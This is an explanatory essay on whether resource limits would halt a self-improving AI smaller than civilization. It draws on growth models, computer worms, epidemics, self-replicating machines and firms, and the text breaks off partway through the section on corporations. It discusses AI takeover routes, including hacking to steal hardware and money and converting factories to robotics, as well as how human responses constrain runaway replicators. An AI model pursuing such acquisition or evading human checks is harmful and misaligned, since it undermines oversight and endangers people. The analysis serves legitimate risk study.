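# Can physical resource limits stop a self-improving AI that is smaller than human civilization?

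## What is the argument that resources limit a self-improving AI?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps make better AI systems, which then do the same work better. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is an intellectual task, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that human intelligence "would be left far behind" and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

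AI systems already automate a major part of AI research and development, according to *Import AI 455* (2026) by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers use the term whenever a model's abilities help to make better models, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential, or for growth that no longer needs people. In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement has begun. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that makes AI capability rise very fast.

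Good wrote about designing better machines but not about manufacturing them. A better design does nothing until it has compute, meaning chips and the operations they perform. Chips turn electricity into heat, and they are made of matter that somebody has to mine, purify and shape. Better software can do more with the same chips. Halving the operations a program needs to reach the same result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, and engineers multiply compute by the efficiency of the software to get effective compute. The argument from resources starts from the fact that even efficient software needs chips to run on.

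### How growth meets a ceiling

Growth is exponential when a quantity increases by the same percentage in every period, so that its doubling time stays constant. If N is the size of a population and r its growth rate, then

dN/dt = rN.

Nothing in this equation ever slows the growth down. The logistic equation adds a brake:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

Here K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the environment can sustain. When N is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When N is half of K, the bracket is one half, and each member adds new members at half the original rate. When N reaches K, the bracket is zero and growth stops.

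Suppose a population starts with one member, would double every day if nothing limited it, and has a food supply that can sustain 1,000 members.

| Day | Exponential growth | Logistic growth (K = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

The two columns are nearly the same for the first five days, so we can't infer much from fast early growth about how near the ceiling is. The starting size affects how soon the population reaches the ceiling, but not its final size. A population that starts with one member and one that starts with a hundred both end at 1,000. A much higher ceiling does not take much longer to reach. If the carrying capacity is one million instead of 1,000, the population passes the halfway mark at about day twenty instead of about day ten.

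Bacteria in a dish can change their number, N, but very little else. A system that improves itself, rather than only copying itself, might also raise its growth rate, r, on the same supplies. It might even raise the carrying capacity, K, by learning to live on less or to use supplies it couldn't reach before. Much of the dispute is about whether K depends only on the environment or also on the system living in it.

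### The argument in steps

The argument that resources would stop a self-improving AI runs as follows.

1. Systems that improve or copy themselves and are smaller than human civilization already exist. Computer worms, pathogens, self-replicating machines and corporations are examples.
2. Each of them grows until it has used up what its surroundings supply, and then it stops.
3. A self-improving AI smaller than civilization would be one more such system.
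4. Therefore it too would grow until it had used up what its surroundings supply, and then it would stop.

It is unclear who first grouped these four examples. A claim similar to the second premise appeared in November 2008, in economist Robin Hanson's *Fund UberTool?*, which discussed companies that make tools for making tools. Hanson described cycles in which one type of tool helps to improve a second, the second a third, and so on until the last helps to improve the first. When the cycle is short and the help is strong, the whole set improves very quickly for a while. Hanson observed that these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, but he allowed for a very few exceptions, no more than three in all of human history. Because the rule has held in nearly every case, it is good evidence about the next ordinary case, but it is weaker evidence about one that somebody has singled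 out because it may be extraordinary.

This argument from analogy can fail in two places. The second premise might be false of some of the examples, or it might be true of all of them for a reason that does not apply to AI, in which case the third premise is weak. A worm that copies itself without changing fits the first premise only because that premise includes the words "or copy". If a worm is stopped because it cannot change itself, it is poor evidence about what would happen to a program that can rewrite itself.

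There is also a gap between the conclusion and what people usually want from it. The conclusion is that the AI would stop once it had used up its surroundings. But human civilization, with its data centres, power stations and mines, is part of those surroundings. An AI that stopped growing only after it had absorbed all of that would satisfy the conclusion to the letter and reassure nobody. To show that an AI would remain smaller than civilization, the argument needs a further premise:

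- The supplies that such an AI can reach run out while it is still smaller than civilization.

In the logistic equation, "smaller than civilization" describes the starting value of N, while the added premise is about the carrying capacity, K. A small starting N does not imply a low K. The population in the table starts at a thousandth of its carrying capacity and grows to fill it. The argument therefore also needs a reason why an AI that starts small would have a low K, for instance that a small system cannot get the supplies that a large one controls.

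### Mahoney's version

On 18 November 2019, Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist who writes data-compression software, posted a message to a mailing list on artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities). He raised three difficulties with the familiar argument that if people can make something smarter than themselves, then that thing can do the same, only faster.

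It takes human civilization to produce such an AI, because no engineer can make an advanced chip alone. The work also takes chemists, toolmakers, power companies, and teachers to train them all. Good's definition compares the machine with individual people, so a machine could meet the definition and still be far less capable than the society that built it. Enough copies of the machine might do the work of a society, but each copy needs chips and electricity, so the number of copies would still depend on the supply of both.

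Mahoney next argued that intelligence depends on knowledge and computing power. On this view, a system improves itself by acquiring computing power, which lets it store and apply more knowledge, and physics limits how fast that can happen. Mahoney thought these limits could be worked out many generations in advance, and he estimated that the physical ceiling was many orders of magnitude above the computing capacity of the time. He concluded that physics rules out a singularity. This conclusion concerns unbounded growth, and a ceiling as high as his estimate would still allow a great deal of growth before a system reached it.

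The remaining limit is the pace of experiments, since nobody can learn faster than the relevant experiments can run. Mahoney's example was human longevity. It takes decades to find out whether a treatment lengthens life, and faster chips do not shorten the wait. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies from the forum LessWrong, records a similar point from Jeff Hawkins, an engineer and brain researcher, that an intelligent machine would need training in each field of expertise, which takes time. The collection's reply is that a machine spread across the internet could learn in billions of places at once and share the results almost instantly. This reply works for experiments that can run in parallel, but not for a single trial that takes thirty years. Research on AI itself mostly avoids such long waits, because an experiment is often a program that runs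 for hours or weeks, and the scarce resource is then compute.

Mahoney's version is stronger than the numbered steps in one respect. It proposes a mechanism instead of relying on precedents, so it would not be weakened if worms and corporations turned out to be bad comparisons. But it also proves less, because limits on speed and a distant physical ceiling do not show that an AI would stop while it was still small.

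Mahoney still disagrees with Good. In *The Future of AI* (2025), he again rejects the premise of an AI that crosses the human level and takes off, this time arguing that there is no single point at which AI passes human intelligence. Computers have long been smarter than people on some tests but not on others. Mahoney adds that even very simple programs can improve themselves recursively. If so, these programs are better examples for the first premise of the argument than the four usually given, and the ability to self-improve does not by itself indicate that an explosion is approaching.

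### Smaller in what?

"Smaller than civilization" needs a unit, and the choice of unit changes the answer.

An AI's size, measured by compute, is the share of the world's chips that it can use. This is the natural measure for a system made of software, but it requires deciding whether to count human brains as computers, since they also process information. If they count, civilization is far larger and the AI's share is smaller.

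An AI could control most of the world's AI chips and still be tiny compared with humanity in terms of energy use. Data centres use only a small part of humanity's energy, and the rest goes to transport, heating, industry and other uses. The AI would therefore have plenty more energy to compete for, whether or not it could obtain any.

An AI's economic output measures how much it can buy. A system that earns a thousandth of the world's income can buy about a thousandth of what the world sells. Income is not a strict limit, though, because companies regularly spend investors' money long before they earn their own.

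These are all measures of what a system has, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares what systems can do. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, lists abilities such as hacking, technology research and economic productivity, and counts them as "superpowers" only if they substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. By that standard, an AI could count as larger than civilization in hacking ability while running on a very small share of the world's chips. An argument about resources has to use one of the measures of what a system has. If "smaller" refers to resources in the first premise and to ability in the third, the conclusion does not follow.

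### Three claims about limits

People who say that resources limit a self-improving AI may mean any of three things: that some limit exists, that the limit is low, or that it keeps the AI from growing faster than society. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

Few people dispute that some limit exists. Hawkins argued that a computer able to design computers that are faster than itself would not lead to infinitely fast ones. Improvement might speed up for a while, but exponential growth consumes matter, energy and time exponentially, "and there are always limits to this". *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) also reviews limits on computation that restrict recursive self-improvement. Defenders of the intelligence explosion can accept such limits. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, in reply to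 Hawkins, grants that physical limits exist but holds that they "easily allow the intelligence required to transform the solar system".

The more interesting question is therefore whether the limit is low enough that an AI would reach it while still smaller than civilization. The existence of a limit does not settle this. Answering it requires figures for chips, power and materials, and an estimate of how much a system can do with each unit of them.

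The claim about pace concerns how fast an AI can grow, not how large it can get. The population in the table can grow to only a thousand times its starting size, but it reaches half that limit in ten days. Now take an AI that could grow to a trillion times its starting size, but whose supply of hardware grows only as fast as a world economy expanding by 3 percent a year. It doubles about every 23 years, so after a century it is about nineteen times its starting size, and no one alive today would see it come near its limit. If the claim about pace is true, an AI can remain manageable without reaching any limit on its size, as long as its suppliers can't be made to expand faster.

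People have long disagreed about how quickly an AI could improve itself. Between 2011 and 2013, the blogger Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu, questioned researchers, including Mahoney, about AI. One question, reprinted in Gyrodiot's *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (2020), was how likely an AI of roughly professional human competence was to modify itself into something vastly superhuman within hours, within days, or in less than five years. At a workshop on intelligence explosions, the futurist Anders Sandberg was struck by how confident some participants were about the speed of the process. Some of them expected it to be fast compared with the time societies take to adapt and develop. Sandberg went on to list limiting factors, which IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from a think tank on emerging technologies, discusses, though it considers Good's vision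 quite plausible.

More recently, METR listed four bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out: data, compute for training new models, compute for running them, and experiments. METR found the evidence for none of these overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, so the claim about pace remains open. An argument for that claim would have to rest largely on compute, since two of the four bottlenecks are shortages of compute and a third, experiments, is often limited by compute too.

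### The objection from acquisition

The main objection to the argument is that an AI need not be limited by the resources it starts with. It could get more out of its hardware by writing better software. It could also acquire existing hardware. The abilities in *Superintelligence 8* include hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and economic productivity to earn money for whatever the AI plans to do next. Or it could have more hardware built. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, described this route to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025. He expects superintelligent AI to be held back at some point by its inability to act directly on the physical world, and to respond by putting its resources into robotics. In his scenario, car factories, which already work with similar components, would switch to making robots, much as factories switched to military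 goods in wartime, and a robot economy could follow within months.

Each route could undermine the added premise about supplies. Better software lets the AI do more with a given K, while theft, purchase and construction increase K. The argument from resources holds only if every route stops producing gains early or produces them slowly.

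## Do worms, pathogens and self-replicating machines stop when their environment is used up?

The claim is that self-replicating systems grow until they use up what their surroundings supply, and then stop. Computer worms are a good first test because researchers recorded the growth of two of them almost minute by minute. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network without anyone's help. To spread, it needs computers with a flaw that lets it in (vulnerable hosts) and network capacity to reach them.

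### Two worms

Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software. Microsoft had released a patch on 26 June 2001, about two weeks before the worm appeared, so the worm's environment was the servers that had not yet been patched. The first version spread slowly because of a programming mistake. It was meant to try internet addresses at random, but every copy began from the same starting number and drew the same list, so new copies mostly retried machines that older copies had already tried. A version without this mistake began to spread on 19 July. Moore, Shannon and claffy, in *Code-Red*, counted the victims by recording every machine that sent probes to a large block of unused internet addresses, where no ordinary traffic should arrive. They found more than 359,000 infected hosts in less than 14 hours, with new infections peaking at over 2,000 a minute.

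The growth looked logistic. If a is the infected share of all vulnerable hosts, the equation from the previous section becomes

da/dt = ra(1 − a),

and Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, found that it fitted the traffic at one site with r at about 1.8 per hour. At that rate the number of infected hosts doubles every 23 minutes at first. The factor 1 − a has a simple meaning here: as the infected share rises, more and more probes land on machines that already have the worm.

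Code Red stopped spreading at midnight Universal Time because its author had programmed it to. Researchers disagree about how much of its environment it had used up by then. Staniford and colleagues concluded that the worm had nearly run out of new servers to infect, but they ignored patching in their model and assumed that infected machines stayed infected. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, dropped both assumptions and estimated that the worm had reached only about 60 percent of the susceptible servers online at 19:00, five hours before the cutoff. In their account, administrators were patching, cleaning and disconnecting machines all day, while the worm's own traffic congested some routers and slowed its search.

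Zou and colleagues chose their model's parameters to match the data, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. But two observations support the model. The number of probes fell during the last hours of the day, whereas a plain logistic curve levels off and never falls. And of roughly 350,000 infected machines, more than 150,000 had stopped sending probes before midnight. Code Red was probably slowing down because people were putting vulnerable machines out of its reach, while a good part of them were still uninfected.

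The worm became active again on 1 August, as programmed, with an early growth rate of about 0.7 per hour. Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable servers had fallen to a little less than 40 percent of what it was before. A worm that guesses addresses at random finds vulnerable servers less often when there are fewer of them, so the smaller supply slowed its growth from the start and also reduced its final size. The growth rate (r) and carrying capacity (K) in the logistic equation are therefore not independent for a system like this.

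Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, was much faster. The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. In a fuller account by the same team, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), they counted at least 75,000 infected hosts and estimated that the worm had reached more than 90 percent of all vulnerable ones within 10 minutes. (They put Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes, longer than the 23 that Staniford's fit implies. On either figure, Slammer's numbers doubled more than 150 times as fast.)

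Starting from one host, the Slammer worm would have reached 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes if it had kept doubling every 8.5 seconds. It slowed because many networks ran out of capacity. After about three minutes the worm was sending more than 55 million probes a second, and a new copy behind a full connection added almost nothing because it took capacity from the copies already there. The worm kept spreading more slowly until few vulnerable hosts were left. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which was too late to save the machines it attacked, whereas Code Red had given administrators most of a day to respond.

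Slammer is the case that best fits the claim, and it ran short of both vulnerable hosts and bandwidth. Vulnerable hosts are a stock, since there is a limited number of them and the worm can use each one only once. Bandwidth is a flow, since a working connection can keep carrying a certain amount of data every second. Running out of a stock ends growth and so limits how large a system can get, while a shortage of a flow only slows growth. This distinction recurs in every case below.

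Neither worm came close to using up the internet. Zou and colleagues cite a survey that found about 6 million Microsoft web servers in the summer of 2001, and Code Red infected about 6 percent of that number. The others had the patch, ran a version that the worm could not infect, or were offline or out of reach. Code Red ran out of hosts only in the sense that few uninfected machines still had the one flaw it could use. A worm that adapts to each machine it meets, such as the AI-driven kind studied in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), can infect a wider range of machines, and patching any single flaw does not protect them all.

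### Epidemics end early

The hosts of a pathogen recover or die, and this changes the mathematics. An infected person has only a limited time in which to pass the infection on. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everybody else is still susceptible. If R0 is below 1, each case produces less than one new case and the outbreak dies out. If R0 is above 1, it can grow. (Models of AI research that feeds on its own results have a similar threshold.)

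Zou and colleagues built their model of Code Red on the standard equations for such an epidemic, the Kermack–McKendrick model. Let S be the number of susceptible people, I the number now infectious, and R the number who have recovered or died, out of a population N. Then

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI.

β measures how readily the infection passes between people, and γ is the rate at which infectious people recover or die. At the start, one infectious person infects βN others per unit of time and stays infectious for 1/γ units of time on average, so R0 = βN/γ.

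The second equation can be written as dI/dt = (βS − γ)I, so the number of infectious people grows only while S is larger than γ/β, or N/R0. With R0 = 2, it peaks when half the population is still susceptible and about 15 percent is infectious. Those people go on to infect others, but the number of infectious people falls from then on.

How many people does it infect before it is over? Dividing the first equation by the third removes time from the problem:

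dS/dR = −(β/γ)S.

If nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, the solution is S = N exp(−R0R/N). When the epidemic ends, nobody is infectious, and everyone who caught the disease is counted in R. Write z for the share of the population that was ever infected. Then R = zN and S = (1 − z)N, and substituting these gives the final-size equation:

z = 1 − exp(−R0z).

The equation has no solution in elementary functions, but trial and error works well. For R0 = 2, putting z = 0.8 into the right-hand side gives 0.798, and putting that back in gives 0.797, where the number settles. So about 80 percent of the population catches the disease, and the rest never do.

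The fifth of people who escape infection can be as easy to infect and to reach as everyone else. By the end, most of the people an infectious person meets have already had the disease. With an R0 of 2, that person infects only 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 others on average, so the last chains of infection break. The share that escapes depends strongly on R0.

| R0 | Susceptible when infections peak | Ever infected | Never infected |
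|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 31% | 69% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 58% | 42% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 94% | 6% |
| 5 | 20% | 99% | 1% |

Epidemics can end before the pathogen runs out of hosts, so it is not literally true that they grow until the supply is exhausted. A pathogen with an R0 only slightly above 1 stops with most of its hosts uninfected. The model assumes that everyone mixes with everyone else, recovery gives permanent immunity, and nobody is born, and none of these assumptions holds in real populations. Births keep supplying new susceptible people, which is why measles could persist in large cities for centuries before there was a vaccine. In such a city, the birth rate helps determine the level at which the pathogen settles.

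Pathogens can also evolve, which Code Red and Slammer could not. A virus with R0 = 2 that can infect only one species of 10,000 animals will infect about 8,000 of them. If a mutation before the outbreak lets it infect a second species of 10,000 equally well, and the two species mix freely, 20,000 animals are susceptible. The virus then infects about 15,900 of them if R0 stays at 2. If the larger population also means more contacts, as the formula R0 = βN/γ implies, R0 rises to 4 and the virus infects about 19,600. The same animals are present with or without the mutation, so the change in the virus alone raises its carrying capacity to about 2 or 2.5 times what it was.

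Pathogens have jumped to new host species many times. The main form of HIV descends from a virus of chimpanzees, which number a few hundred thousand, and it now infects tens of millions of people. Such a jump is possible only because carrying capacity depends on the pathogen as well as on its environment.

Evolution, however, is an unreliable way for a virus to find new hosts. Mutations are copying errors, and most of them harm the virus or make no difference. A useful one has to occur in an infected animal that happens to meet a suitable new host, and a shortage of hosts does not make this more likely. A system that could deliberately look for new supplies would not have to wait for such a coincidence, although it might still fail to find any.

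### Machines that build themselves

In the middle of the twentieth century, the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the version of the idea that is closest to engineering. The machine floats in a sea of spare parts and carries a memory tape with instructions. It picks up one part at a time, throws it back if it isn't the one the tape specifies, and otherwise attaches it to what it has built so far. When the body of the new machine is complete, the old one copies its tape into it and switches it on.

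Von Neumann also developed a more abstract model, in which the machine is a pattern on a grid of cells, and proved that self-reproduction is possible in it. The proof doesn't show what happens when resources run out, because his definition of a general-purpose constructor assumes an indefinitely large supply of every kind of part. He made that assumption because he was asking whether a machine could copy itself at all.

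In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a self-replicating factory for the Moon. NASA published the design as *Replicating systems concepts* (1982). The factory starts as a 100-ton "seed" that unfolds into a disc 120 metres across. Robots strip-mine the soil around the disc, and separate parts of the factory extract useful elements from the soil, make them into components, and assemble the components into machines. A roof of solar cells covers the factory and grows with it. Freitas and Zachary assumed that, after a year of setting up, the seed could make 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one complete copy.

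In Freitas and Zachary's projections, output after 18 years differs by a factor of about 300 depending on how the work is organised, even though the seed, soil and sunlight are the same. If each seed builds only its own copy, the number of seeds doubles every year and reaches about 131,000, with an output of some 13 million tons a year. If all existing machines instead join in building the next copy, each new seed is ready sooner and can start contributing sooner. Output then reaches more than 4 billion tons a year, which Freitas and Zachary put at roughly the annual industrial output of all human civilization.

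Engineers say such a factory has full closure if it can make every component of every machine in it, including the machines that make the components. The NASA design aimed at full closure, but no one has demonstrated it. The closest estimates Freitas and Zachary give are from earlier studies of space manufacturing without self-replication, which concluded that 90 to 96 percent closure was attainable. The remaining 4 to 10 percent would have to come from Earth. These "vitamin parts" would include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

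A factory that can make 96 percent of its own parts can still have its growth limited by the missing 4 percent. Each 100-ton copy would need 4 tons of parts from Earth. If Earth sent only 4 tons a year, the factory would add one copy a year, however much soil and sunlight it had, so its growth would be linear instead of exponential. Producing 4 billion tons of such machinery a year would require launching 160 million tons of parts from Earth each year. A replicator that depends on a supplier for even a small part of itself can't outgrow that supplier's deliveries for long. This is perhaps the best support that self-replicating machines offer for the argument from resources, because advanced chips are the kind of part that a small system would struggle to make.

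The difficulty is that each machine added to close a gap brings new parts of its own. Suppose that every part on the list calls, on average, for λ further parts that are not yet on it. A factory that starts with n parts then needs

n(1 + λ + λ² + ...) = n/(1 − λ)

parts in all, provided λ is less than 1. With λ = 0.5 the list doubles, and with λ = 0.9 it becomes ten times as long. If λ is 1 or more, the list never ends and closure is impossible. Freitas and Zachary point out that industry on Earth must have closure, because people and machines already make all the machines there are. How small a part of industry could manage on its own is another matter, and they wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a later engineering study, still treats near-total closure as the most critical issue for self-replication.

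A population of self-replicating machines could also stop growing for reasons other than a lack of resources. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) expect that a replicator would probably wear out or be damaged after some number of copies, or that its owners would switch it to other work once there were enough replicators. The lunar factory is likewise designed to alternate between growing and making useful products. Its designers expected local minerals to run out eventually, and proposed then sending new seeds to fresh sites.

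No fully self-replicating robot or factory has ever grown in the wild. By 1981 engineers had built simple devices that copied themselves in specially prepared surroundings, and programs that copy themselves are common. Beyond that, the evidence on self-replicating machines consists of designs and calculations. We can use them to work out what would limit such a machine if somebody built one, but they are not observations of machines that grew and then stopped.

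### Replicators that eat living matter

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) gives the most detailed of these calculations. It examines an old fear about nanotechnology, that microscopic robots might escape and turn all living things into copies of themselves. Living matter would supply both the carbon to build the robots and the chemical energy to run them. Freitas estimated that the smallest such robot would consist of about 70 million atoms and would take perhaps 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing else slowed replication, the descendants of a single robot would consume all life on Earth in about two hours.

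Travel time and shortages of some chemical elements would slow the spread of self-replicating robots. Robots carried by the wind from one starting point would take about a month to spread around the globe, though releasing them at ten thousand places could cut this to about six hours. In the designs Freitas examined, the worst shortage was of sulphur, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

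Waste heat is the more general obstacle. With the chemistry Freitas thought likely, building a kilogram of robot would release about 100 megajoules, around five times as much as burning a kilogram of wood. The Earth can shed extra heat only by warming up and radiating more into space. Freitas considered a case in which the robots must keep the average surface temperature below 27°C. They multiply at full speed until they amount to about 0.001 percent of all living matter. The remaining seventeen doublings would have taken less than half an hour at that rate, but the need to shed heat stretches them to about seven months. Each doubling now takes about twice as long as the one before, so the robots add roughly the same mass every day. As with the lunar factory on a fixed ration of parts, a limited flow makes growth linear instead of exponential but does not stop it.

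If the robots warmed the planet by only about 4°C, roughly the level that Freitas thought climate monitoring would detect at once, they would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. That figure is rough and probably too long, because it assumes that the robots release 100 megajoules of heat for every kilogram of living matter. Only about 23 percent of living matter is carbon, and Freitas takes this as the limit on the robots' final mass. Building that smaller mass would release less heat, so the robots could finish sooner for the same warming.

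Carbon would eventually run out, but the amount available depends on the machine's design. Freitas considered robots that live on the seabed and use methane trapped there, which holds at least ten times as much carbon as all living things. Robots made mainly of silicon, aluminium and other elements common in rock would need very little carbon. They would depend on sunlight instead, and Freitas estimated that they would need at least 2.6 years to equal the mass of all life on Earth. The heat limit also depends on the design. In theory, a nearly reversible chemistry could release a thousandth of the heat, and the last doubling could then take less than twenty minutes without boiling the water or burning the food supply. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, so the limit stands for now, but lifting it would require a discovery in chemistry rather than more resources from the Earth.

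Freitas relied on people to stop the robots, not on any of these limits. In the abstract, he calls "our determination and readiness to stop them" the most important limit, and the heat matters in the paper mainly because satellites could detect it, which would give people time to respond. People also limited Code Red by patching many of the computers it could have infected. Such opposition works only if it is faster than the growth it opposes, and Slammer spread faster than people could respond.

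### Copying and improving

Freitas and Zachary distinguish several things a self-replicating machine might do. It replicates when it makes a complete copy of itself, grows when it gets larger but keeps its original design, and evolves when it changes its own structure or functions and becomes more complex. A machine can do any one of these without the others, and an argument about self-improving AI mainly concerns evolution.

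Slammer could only replicate. Its author made two mistakes in the code that picked random addresses, so each copy tried far fewer addresses than the whole internet contains. All 75,000 copies inherited the fault and none could repair it. Code Red had a worse fault of the same kind and was a minor nuisance until a person fixed it. It then infected 359,000 hosts, although the number of vulnerable servers had not increased. The lunar factory would grow as well as replicate, but its designers expected to improve it by remote control from Earth. Of the systems in this section, only pathogens change themselves without human help, and those changes are undirected.

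When a system only copies itself, its needs and its waste grow in proportion to its numbers. Twice as many worms need twice as many hosts, and twice as many robots give off twice as much heat. It is therefore reasonable to estimate such a system's maximum size from its environment, as one would for bacteria in a dish. An improvement can change how much each copy needs or gives off, or what it can use. A machine that gives off a thousandth of the heat can multiply much further before heat slows it, and a virus that can infect a second species gains a supply of hosts that already existed. The earlier doubt about using worms as evidence therefore applies to every fixed design, unless there is a separate reason to think that revisions would soon run out or would not help.

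Limited flow rates and dependence on suppliers would constrain an AI too. Limited bandwidth slowed the Slammer worm within minutes, while it most likely still had hosts left to infect. A lunar factory that had to import 4 percent of its parts would grow no faster than those parts were delivered. An AI that depends on people for chips and electricity is limited in the same way, unless it can improve its software enough to compensate or find chips elsewhere. These cases don't show how far such improvements could go, because hardly any of the systems could improve themselves. Corporations regularly change their products, methods and suppliers, so they are a harder test of whether resource limits can stop growth.

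## What stops corporations from growing and improving without end?

Corporations are the closest of the four examples to a self-improving AI. They plan, hire clever people, and work at becoming more capable by raising money to buy computers and pay for research into better tools, including AI itself. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, argues from such facts that superhuman intelligences already exist. The post counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, along with its people. By that definition, many organisations can do things that no single person can.

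The post quotes an objection by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute on the risks of advanced AI. Muehlhauser reserved "super-human" for an agent at least as good as people at nearly every human skill, and few organisations are outstanding at composing music or proving theorems. Organisations also consist of people, whose brains have to fit inside their skulls, while an AI could be as large as a warehouse. The post's author replied that an organisation needs only the skills that serve its goals, and that many organisations have warehouses of computers too. The point about warehouses doesn't fully answer the objection, because in 2012 people still made the main decisions in such firms, and buying more computers did not enlarge their brains. The objection becomes weaker as firms let AI make more of their decisions.

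Despite its title, the post ends with the concern that some of these organisations might have goals that are bad for people. It doesn't explain why they haven't already set off an intelligence explosion. The example supports the argument from resources only if a shortage of resources is holding them back.

### Diminishing returns

One commenter on the post answered that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns, with each additional employee adding less than the one before. Another thought this was true of anything built from many parts. For example, doubling the processors in a computing cluster does not halve the time a calculation takes, because the processors also have to exchange data. This commenter expected the overhead to eventually cancel the gain from adding more processors, and gave this as one of many reasons not to worry about a singularity.

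A participant who writes as gwern disputed that inference. Diminishing returns mean only that each unit of input yields less than the last, and output can still grow exponentially if the inputs grow fast enough. Gwern's notes, *Scientific stagnation*, give an example. World population rose from about 1.6 billion in 1900 to 6 billion in 2000. If each scientist became half as productive over the century but the number of scientists grew as fast as the population, science would still have produced almost twice as much per year in 2000 as in 1900.

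Growth then depends heavily on where the inputs come from. Suppose a system's output is the square root of its input. If someone else increases its input by 10 percent a year, its output grows exponentially, by 4.9 percent a year. If it has to get new inputs from its own output, its percentage growth rate halves each time its input quadruples, so its growth is no longer exponential. Gwern's reply therefore works well for a science that can draw on a growing population, but less well for a system that can draw only on its own results.

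The commenters also disagreed about how much overhead is unavoidable. One described databases spread over many machines, where the total work of looking things up grows in proportion to n log n for n machines. Going from a thousand machines to a million then only doubles the work per machine, and the commenter expected such a system to exhaust the planet's resources before it became too slow. This works for tasks that divide into independent pieces. Another commenter objected that many problems in AI become exponentially harder as they get larger. Doubling the computing power might then add only one city to the longest route that a computer can plan for a travelling salesman. This objection holds for perfect solutions, but people and firms mostly settle for good approximate ones, which often take much less computing power to find.

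### What limits a firm

Giving an employee an instruction can be cheaper than negotiating a contract for every task. *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that one enormous firm doesn't produce everything because the cost of organising work rises as a firm takes on more. Managers of a large firm find it harder to put people and machines where they are most useful, and they make more mistakes. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as another firm would spend on organising it. Technology can change this limit. Coase thought the telephone and the telegraph would tend to make firms larger by reducing the cost of organising work at a distance, but would make them smaller if they reduced the cost of using markets even more.

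In 1959 the economist Edith Penrose proposed a limit on how fast firms can grow. New managers are of little use until they have worked with the existing ones, who have to train them while doing their own jobs. If each manager can train one other every two years, management can at most double in that time, however much money the firm has. A firm that expands faster becomes less efficient. A firm that has grown fast in one period should therefore slow down in the next, as *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* points out. Penrose set no limit on a firm's final size, as *Financial Structure, Firm Size and Financial Growth of Non-Financial Firms* (2023) makes clear. The paper also notes that she argued mostly from case histories and admitted that the theory was hard to test.

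Other limits come from outside the firm. Customers have only so much money to spend on any one product, competitors take some of it, and governments can fine a firm, block its mergers or break it up.

None of these limits is a shortage of matter or energy. Firms sometimes run short of materials, and AI companies now compete for chips, but a typical firm stops expanding long before it has used up the steel, electricity or labour available to it. Customers' money is the closest equivalent to the food that limits bacteria in a dish, but a firm can deliberately enter a new market when its old one is full.

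### How companies grow and disappear

If all firms grew until they reached the same carrying capacity, many would be close to that size. *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (Axtell, 2001) found no such cluster in 1997 census figures for about 5.5 million American firms. Instead, the number of firms above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, so firms with more than 1,000 employees are about a tenth as common as firms with more than 100. Each industry could still have its own carrying capacity, which would not show up in figures for the whole economy.

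There is slight evidence of a limit on the size of the largest firms. Over most of the range, tripling the size cuts the number of firms to about a third, but the last step cuts it to an eighth, from 48 firms to six. No firm had more than 797,161 employees. That is less than 1 percent of American workers, so even the largest firm was far from exhausting the country's labour supply.

Zhang, Kempes and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies*, studied how growth changes with size, using the accounts of 31,553 companies on American markets and 3,160 on Chinese ones. A company's net income, I, rises with its assets, A, but less than in proportion:

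I = cA^0.85,

where c is a constant. (The exponent for China is 0.83.) A company that becomes ten times as large earns only about seven times as much. Its assets grow through this income and through borrowing. The average American company finances about half of its assets with debt at any size, so every dollar of income supports two dollars of new assets:

dA/dt = 2cA^0.85.

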